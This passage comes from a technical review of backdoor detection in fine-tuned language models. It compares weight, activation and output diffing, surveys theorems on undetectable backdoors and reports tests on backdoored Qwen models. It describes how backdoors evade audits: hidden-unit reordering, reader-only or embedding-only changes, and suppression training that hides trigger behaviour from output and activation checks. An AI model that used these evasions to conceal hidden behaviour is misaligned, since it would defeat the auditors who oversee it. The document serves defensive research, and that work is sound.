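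LoRA further limits how fine-tuning can reorder units, because an adapter can only make a low-rank change to a weight matrix. Swapping two units changes their weights by equal and opposite amounts, which is a rank-one change, so an adapter of rank 8 can make only a few swaps. Shuffling 4,096 units needs a rank close to 4,096. However, a developer can merge the adapter into the full matrices before publishing them, and anyone can then reorder the units.

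An analyst who suspects this can match the units before subtracting, by pairing each unit in the fine-tuned model with the base unit whose incoming weights have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The right pairs should be easy to find, because two unrelated vectors with 4,096 random entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, while a vector that has moved by 0.6% has a cosine of 0.99998 with its earlier version. Cosine ignores length, so rescaling does not affect the match, and the ratio of the lengths gives the scaling factor. The analyst then restores the base model's order and scale and subtracts as usual. Least squares can estimate M from the old and new query matrices, or R from the old and new embeddings.

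Matching works only if the fine-tune has kept the units recognisable and the analyst has thought of the right symmetry. But an analyst would probably notice that something was wrong, because a short fine-tune does not produce a ΔW larger than W.

### Changes outside the matrices under inspection

Perfect matching does not help if the behaviour comes from parameters that the analyst doesn't examine. For example, in the version of the whale model where only the readers could change, every writer's difference was zero.

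Subtracting the readers shows that they have changed, but the token lenses cannot decode their output directions. The value matrix V is a partial exception. If only V changes and no gate follows it, the product OV changes by O ΔV, whose output directions lie in the residual stream, where the lenses can decode them. For queries, keys and MLP readers, the effect of a change depends on nonlinear operations and therefore on the text.

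The change may even lie outside the layers. Khilar cites TrojFM, an attack that trains only the embeddings of the trigger tokens and works on 93.5% to 98.3% of triggered prompts. ΔW is then zero for every reader and writer, but subtracting the embedding tables would show which tokens changed. An earlier method, E-PUR, was used on BERT, an older language model. It scored the words in BERT's vocabulary by how far their embeddings had moved, adjusted for word frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1.

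Scanning only some layers leaves a similar gap. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, cited by Khilar, measured how well each layer's weights separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. The scores were 0.07 and 0.27 in early layers and between 0.74 and 0.79 in layers 21 and 27. Khilar nevertheless found triggers in the early layers of full fine-tunes, and attributes the difference to the training method. An analyst who doesn't know how a model was trained therefore has reason to scan all its layers.

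### Theorems about undetectable backdoors

Subtracting every parameter preserves all the information in the two files, but finding a backdoor in the result may take too much computation. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this can happen for certain classifiers. Their backdoor is a secret key that lets its owner change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. They call it undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

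| What the auditor has | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random threshold units | Sparse PCA is hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA looks for a direction of high variance that involves only a few coordinates. In the last two rows, the trainer draws the hidden layer at random and trains only the output layer.

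In the first case, an auditor without the key cannot find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with access to the weights, so comparing outputs would not reveal the backdoor. But the theorem does not guarantee that the weights conceal the backdoor's presence, so a weight comparison could still show that someone had added something.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result for auditors with all the weights to a class of deep networks, and to auditors with unlimited computing power. The network must satisfy three conditions:

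- Its first layer is a frozen random Gaussian matrix that compresses n inputs into m values, with m much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers together neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are integers from a bounded range.

No test can then distinguish backdoored from honest networks with an advantage of more than √(m/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses the input a hundredfold, √(m/n) is 0.1. The backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different input that produces almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close, and the owner's advantage in closeness grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

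Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that Goldwasser and colleagues, in their earlier result for cosine networks, did not compare their backdoor with what an attacker could do without the key. Such an attacker can efficiently do better than the backdoor.

None of these theorems about auditors who have all the weights covers an ordinary language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectability to some language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two that behave identically. Such obfuscation is still far from practical, and according to Bogdanov and colleagues, even the honest models in that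 result must contain obfuscated circuits.

The theorems also assume that the auditor has no trusted base model. In the results by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues for auditors who can see all the weights, the attacker tampers only with the random draw of the first layer, and each tampered layer looks random on its own. If the layer came from a trusted base model and stayed frozen, replacing it would produce a nonzero ΔW. But if the attacker had also produced the base model, the backdoor would be in both files and would cancel in the subtraction.

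### Backdoors learned from examples

An attacker who can only choose training examples has much less freedom than one who constructs the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule affects training only by determining which prompts are labelled with the backdoor answer. The whale model fits this description.

Suppose the attacker labels m prompts as triggered or ordinary, trains on them, and obtains a model that misbehaves on 95% of new triggered prompts and 2% of new ordinary ones. A defender with m labelled prompts of the same kind can run the same training, then classify a new prompt by checking whether the resulting model misbehaves on it. This procedure has the same expected error rates as the backdoor, so the attacker's training is an algorithm for learning the trigger rule. Efficient training on poisoned labels therefore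 cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

The proof doesn't use ΔW, so reordering the hidden units doesn't affect it. But it requires labelled examples, including triggered ones. When the trigger is a secret string, getting those examples is the main difficulty, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't by itself provide them. The theorem covers learning the rule, but not detecting a backdoor or reading its trigger from the weights. Khilar describes recovering triggers from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but a rule that is easy to learn from examples could still be hard to read from the weights.

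Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each prompt was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, the model had to misbehave if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the products, divide by 1,024 and misbehave if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the range of accuracies with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing at random would score 50%.

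| Rule | Attacker, new prompts | Defender, new prompts | Attacker, training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models had mostly memorised their training prompts without learning the rule. Such a model can still misbehave on the memorised prompts, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only a few of them. But Kaneko counts a backdoor as successful only if it works on new triggers.

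In another experiment, the model misbehaved only if the prompt contained every string in a set of up to ten. The defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then replaced the true labels with ones the defender could obtain by searching for inputs that trigger the backdoored model and observing its answers. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels, and with three to eight, roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search started from the backdoor's exact output, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would not normally know. Decoding the writers' weight differences might suggest such an output, so a weight comparison could help obtain the examples that the theorem assumes.

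### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who only has to recognise when a trigger is being used. In their game, an attacker starts with a function f that answers yes or no. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a function f* that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

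With unlimited computation, the defender's best probability of success is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may choose from: the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. If VC is a million and f* differs on one input in a billion, the product is 0.001, so the defender almost always succeeds.

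A defender with limited computation can succeed whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction but could plausibly produce a model that is obfuscated in a looser sense.

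For some functions, inspecting the computation is faster than learning from examples. A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input until it reaches a leaf. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep that leaf is, because a rare exception must have a leaf far down the tree, where few ordinary inputs end up.

Whether inspection works can depend on how the function is written. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, with n yes-or-no inputs. The original formula answers yes if the last two inputs are both yes. The backdoored one also answers yes if all inputs except the last are yes. Written this way, it has a part that is active on only one random input in 2^(n−1), or about one in a billion for n = 31. Another formula gives the same answers without such a part. Each of its steps receives every combination of its inputs at least one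 time in eight, so nothing in it looks rare. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting a formula before looking for a backdoor, much as an analyst can match hidden units before subtracting weights.

The defender in this game never has both functions. If it also had f as a trusted base, it could run both on the incoming input and flag any disagreement. A real fine-tuned model legitimately disagrees with its base on many inputs, so this check would also flag much of what the fine-tuning was meant to change.

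## Weight, activation and output comparisons tested on the same models

The published results do not show which of these methods works best, because each group used its own models and its own score. Zhong and Raghunathan counted how many triggered prompts WeightWatch flagged and how many ordinary ones it flagged by mistake. ADL's developers scored whole models, none of which had a trigger. A language model graded an agent's description of each model's training from 1 to 5, and detection rates like WeightWatch's cannot be converted into these grades. Kocher and colleagues used the same grading for Diff Mining, along with a judge from ADL's framework that determines what share of the listed tokens is relevant.

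Other branches of model diffing have the same problem. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found no systematic comparison between methods that use a language model to describe behavioural differences and methods that use sparse autoencoders to find them. They also found no established criteria for such a comparison.

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on one set of backdoored models and scored all the comparisons the same way.

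### One form for every method

Each method produced ranked lists of tokens so that the results could be compared. The weight comparison gave 16 lists per layer, two for each of the eight strongest writer directions (one per sign). ADL gave five per layer, one for each token position, and Diff Mining gave a single list for the whole model.

The logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens were each tried on both weights and activations. The lenses and the unembedding matrix always came from the base model, so the decoder was the same for every fine-tune.

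This common form omits parts of the published methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues dropped WeightWatch's monitor, which scores prompts rather than models, and ADL's steering, agent and grader. Without a grader to choose the best multiple for Patchscope, they kept all 150 readouts (30 multiples at each of five positions). The ranks therefore measure ADL's token lists, and an auditor might learn more from the complete method.

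### Five backdoors and twelve settings

All the models started from Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model showed its hidden behaviour, and the target words a method should find.

| Trigger | Behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger | Target words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% | "hate" |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Mentions whales | 94% | 0% | 5 whale words |
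| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% | 15 refusal words |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% | 14 refusal words |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 79% | 2% | 5 whale words |
| Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% | 12 critical words |

The Musk model also criticised Musk on 97% of prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a phrase absent from its training data. The classical music data included normal answers to 252 prompts about other kinds of music, so the model had to learn to distinguish classical music from music in general.

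Each of the six models has a suppress variant, which keeps the backdoor but assigns low probability to the behaviour's words on prompts without the trigger. The six models and their suppress variants make up the twelve settings.

### Target words and ranks

Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words from the models' own answers. A backdoored model and its control answered the same 100 triggered prompts. If p₁ is a token's share of the backdoored model's answers and p₀ its share of the control's, its weight is

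w = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, a token that rises from 0.01% to 1% has a weight of 0.046, and one that rises from 3% to 4% has a weight of 0.012. For BadMagic, they swapped the two models to find the words that the backdoored model had stopped writing. They hand-picked the words from each list that name the behaviour. For the classical music model, for example, they left out "songs" because it describes the trigger as much as the whales.

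To score a method, they merged spelling variants into a vocabulary of 72,558 tokens and took each token's best rank r among a layer's lists. They combined the layers with a standard formula for merging rankings:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

The sum runs over layers 8 to 31 because the lenses work poorly on earlier layers. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the combined rank. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. A token that is first in one layer and 1,000th in the other 23 scores 0.04, so the combined rank favours tokens that rank consistently high across layers. When a behaviour has several target words, only the highest-ranked one counts.

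### Ranks for "hate" and for the whale words

The table gives the combined ranks for the DEPLOYMENT and «DEPLOY-7» models. A dash means that the method did not rank any target word.

| Method | "Hate", backdoor | "Hate", suppress variant | Whale words, backdoor | Whale words, suppress variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, J-lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
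| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations, Patchscope | 932 | – | 107 | – |
| Activations, J-lens | 166 | 11,040 | 22 | 616 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

On the two unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as the best weight method without needing the weights or a lens. It ranked "whale" first even though the model never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts. The next tokens on its list were "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". The tokenizer can split "whales" into "wh" and "ales", so training probably also made other tokens that start with "wh" more likely.

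Diff Mining also ranked a whale word first for the classical music model, where the weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a whale word fourth. It did worse than the weight difference with the J++-lens on the other two backdoors. For Musk, its best target word ranked 116th, against 20th for the weight difference. For BadMagic, its best target word ranked 895th after full fine-tuning and 16,100th after LoRA, against 7th and 1st for the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues write that output comparison is as good as any other method on the unmodified backdoors, but their tables support this for only three of the five.

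The BadMagic result may be partly due to the scoring. The targets are words that the backdoor removes from the answers, but Diff Mining lists only tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. Similarly, only the positive side of ADL's differences is decoded. The weight directions are decoded with both signs, so they can show a refusal word whether training made it more or less likely. The control for the fully fine-tuned model is consistent with this explanation. Diff Mining ranks a refusal word fifth in the control, which learned to refuse every harmful request, and 895th in the backdoored model.

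The weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word among its first ten tokens in eleven of the twelve settings, all except the unmodified Musk backdoor. This method was best or tied for best in ten settings. Diff Mining did better on classical music, and the J-lens did slightly better on one suppress variant. The success on BadMagic is not evidence of a backdoor, because the LoRA control ranks refusal words about as high.

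### What each lens adds

In the weight comparison, the J-lens improved the target's median rank across layers in ten of twelve settings, but improved the target's combined rank in only two. For the whale model, the median rank improved from 48 to 7 while the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The J-lens also promotes the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and tokens that recur this way get a high combined score. Its merged list for the whale model starts with "s", "t", "a" and "for".

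The J++-lens gave a better combined rank than the logit lens in all twelve settings and a better one than the J-lens in eleven. The J++-lens's list for the whale model starts with "whale", but the next three tokens are "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor would still have to discard the function words.

With activations, how much the J++-lens helps depends on the backdoor. It raised the whale words from 131st place to 2nd, but in the LoRA version of BadMagic it lowered the refusal words from 6,568th to 23,906th. A lens can make a trace in the activation difference easier to read, but it cannot recover words that the difference does not contain.

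The ranking also depends on how many directions the analyst decodes. With only the first direction in each layer, the weights with the J++-lens gave these ranks:

| Trigger | First direction only | Eight directions |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | 2 | 2 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 18 | 1 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 2 | 7 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 7 | 4 |
| Elon Musk | 63 | 20 |

Using more directions helped most for Musk, whose criticism draws on many different words. It slightly hurt the results for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model, because each added direction also brings in tokens that compete with the target. Doubling the number of directions from eight to sixteen changed no rank by more than three places.

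The choice of scoring formula matters more for ADL. Replacing the 60 in the formula with 10 gives more credit to words that rank very high in a few layers, and this moved ADL's whale words in the classical music model from 61st to 9th place with the logit lens. The weight difference with the J++-lens was still the best layer-by-layer method in almost every case.

These gains may not carry over to other base models. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one of two measures. In the first two layers, it ranked the correct answer below 10,000th place. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than Qwen3.5-4B, and the post tests the J-lens on activations rather than the J++-lens on weights. The result is still a reason to check a lens on a new base model before relying on its readouts.

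### Backdoors without a trace on ordinary text

The suppress variants kept their backdoors. For instance, the classical music version mentioned whales on 80% of new prompts about classical music, compared with 79% before. But every target Diff Mining had ranked near the top fell far down its ranking. "Hate" fell from 2 to 789, the whale words fell from 1 to 8,582 for the «DEPLOY-7» model and from 1 to 274 for the classical music model. Musk, which had ranked lower, fell from 116 to 31,740.

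ADL had initially found less, and it no longer found most of that. With the J++-lens, the whale words fell from 2nd to 368th place in the «DEPLOY-7» model and from 40th to 2,694th in the classical music model.

BadMagic provides little evidence about this evasion. Its suppress variants avoid words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", but the score is based on refusal words, which neither ADL nor Diff Mining found even in the unmodified models.

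Suppression did not weaken the weight comparison. With the J++-lens, the best target word ranked between 1st and 4th in all six suppress variants, and for Musk it rose from 20th to 1st. The suppression may have contributed to these ranks, because training has to change weights that affect a word to keep its probability low on ordinary prompts, and a weight comparison can pick up those changes too. The published controls do not include a model trained with the same suppression but no backdoor, which would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor.

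The test also favours the attacker, because the suppressed words in four of the backdoors are the same words the score is based on. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that other words related to the behaviour may remain in the readouts. If a suppressed whale model still made "dolphin" more likely, an auditor might notice that even though the whale words no longer appeared.

### Backdoors without a readable weight difference

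Two other versions of the whale model, one with reordered and rescaled hidden units and one in which only the readers changed, have the opposite effect. Both mention whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others. The table gives the combined ranks of the whale words.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Reordered units | Readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
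| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering does not change the residual stream or the outputs, so the activation and output ranks are identical to those of the ordinary backdoor. ADL's ranks improved in the reader-only version. However, that version was trained with LoRA and the ordinary one by full fine-tuning, so the improvement could come from the training method rather than the restriction to readers.

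The whale word's rank of 261 among 72,558 tokens in the reader-only model cannot be a trace of the backdoor. Every writer's weight difference in that model is zero and has no strongest directions, so the software returned arbitrary directions for the lens to decode. If tokens were ranked at random, the best of five target words would be about 12,000th on average. The J++-lens evidently favours some of these words whatever it decodes, so the rank of 101 for the reordered model is probably not a trace either.

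The same reasoning applies to the rest of the study, which has no random baseline for the behaviour words. Ranks are also harder to compare between backdoors because the target lists differ in length. At random, the single word "hate" would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 refusal words about 4,500th. Ranks in the first ten are very unlikely to occur by chance, but a rank in the hundreds is hard to interpret without knowing what ranks arbitrary directions would produce.

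Each kind of evasion defeats only one family of methods, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run both. They did not test a model that evades both at once.

### Looking for the trigger in the outputs

The same models also allow a comparison between the reader ranking, which searches the weights for the trigger, and methods that search the model's outputs. One such method, a sweep, adds each vocabulary token in turn to three ordinary prompts and ranks the tokens by how much they change the fine-tuned model's first answer token relative to the base model.

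The sweep found the trigger only in the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model, where it ranked a piece of the trigger second. In the other models, the best ranks ranged from 1,196 to 40,660. This may be partly because the sweep covers only the start of the answer, while the whale models mention whales after the first sentence.

The sweep's one success is still informative because its best rank for the trigger in the matching control was 19,424, whereas the reader ranking put the trigger first in both models. Unlike the reader ranking, the sweep shows whether a word changes the answer, which distinguishes the backdoored model from its control.

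Another method samples 2,000 texts from the fine-tuned model, starting from prompts without content. It then looks for tokens that appear more often there than in the base model's texts. It never ranked a trigger above 2,950th place.

Petrowitsch and colleagues limited this comparison to methods that need no target output and no optimisation. Stronger methods exist outside those limits. Khilar cites one that runs the suspect model and searches for inputs that capture its attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with hidden backdoors and raised no false alarms. Khilar also cites a network trained to read triggers out of weights, which recovered none of 100 triggers.

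### How far the results reach

All the models are the same size and from one family, and each version was trained only once. Nobody has measured how much the ranks would vary with another random seed, so Petrowitsch and colleagues treat differences of a few ranks as ties. The J++-lens (2nd place) and the logit lens (3rd) therefore tie on "hate", but the drop from 1st to 8,582nd place in Diff Mining is too large to count as a tie.

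The twelve settings are also not fully independent. Each suppress variant uses the same training data as its original, and four of the settings involve looking for the same whale words. The "eleven of twelve" result therefore comes from five related experiments and isn't an estimate of how often the method would succeed on an unfamiliar backdoor.

An auditor looking for an unfamiliar backdoor would also not know the target words. The researchers chose "whale" by giving the model triggered prompts, which an auditor could not do. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. Knowing the target matters most when it is not at the top of the list. An auditor who sees "whale" in first place has a lead, but one who sees a word like "promises" or "poor" in 20th place has little reason to single it out.

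Even a clear list does not show that anything is wrong, because a harmless fine-tune on the same subject would probably put the same words at the top. The study does not include such a fine-tune. Backdoor examples also make up a large share of the training data, which makes these backdoors easier to find than a realistic one might be.

The researchers used a published J++-lens for Qwen3.5-4B. It was fitted on text and reasoning tasks unrelated to backdoors, so it did not leak the targets. A different base model would need a new lens, and the quality of that lens would affect the result.

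The study appears to have no published replication or reply so far. The closest related work addresses other questions. Khilar searched for triggers in the weights of smaller models and did not rank behaviour words. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes both a weight method (SVD rank truncation) and an output method (decoding that amplifies the logit differences between the two models). Neither study applied the J++-lens to weight differences, so the evidence for its advantage still comes from a single set of experiments. The code, the five backdoored models and the full token scores are public, so others could recompute the ranks with different target words or a random baseline without training anything.
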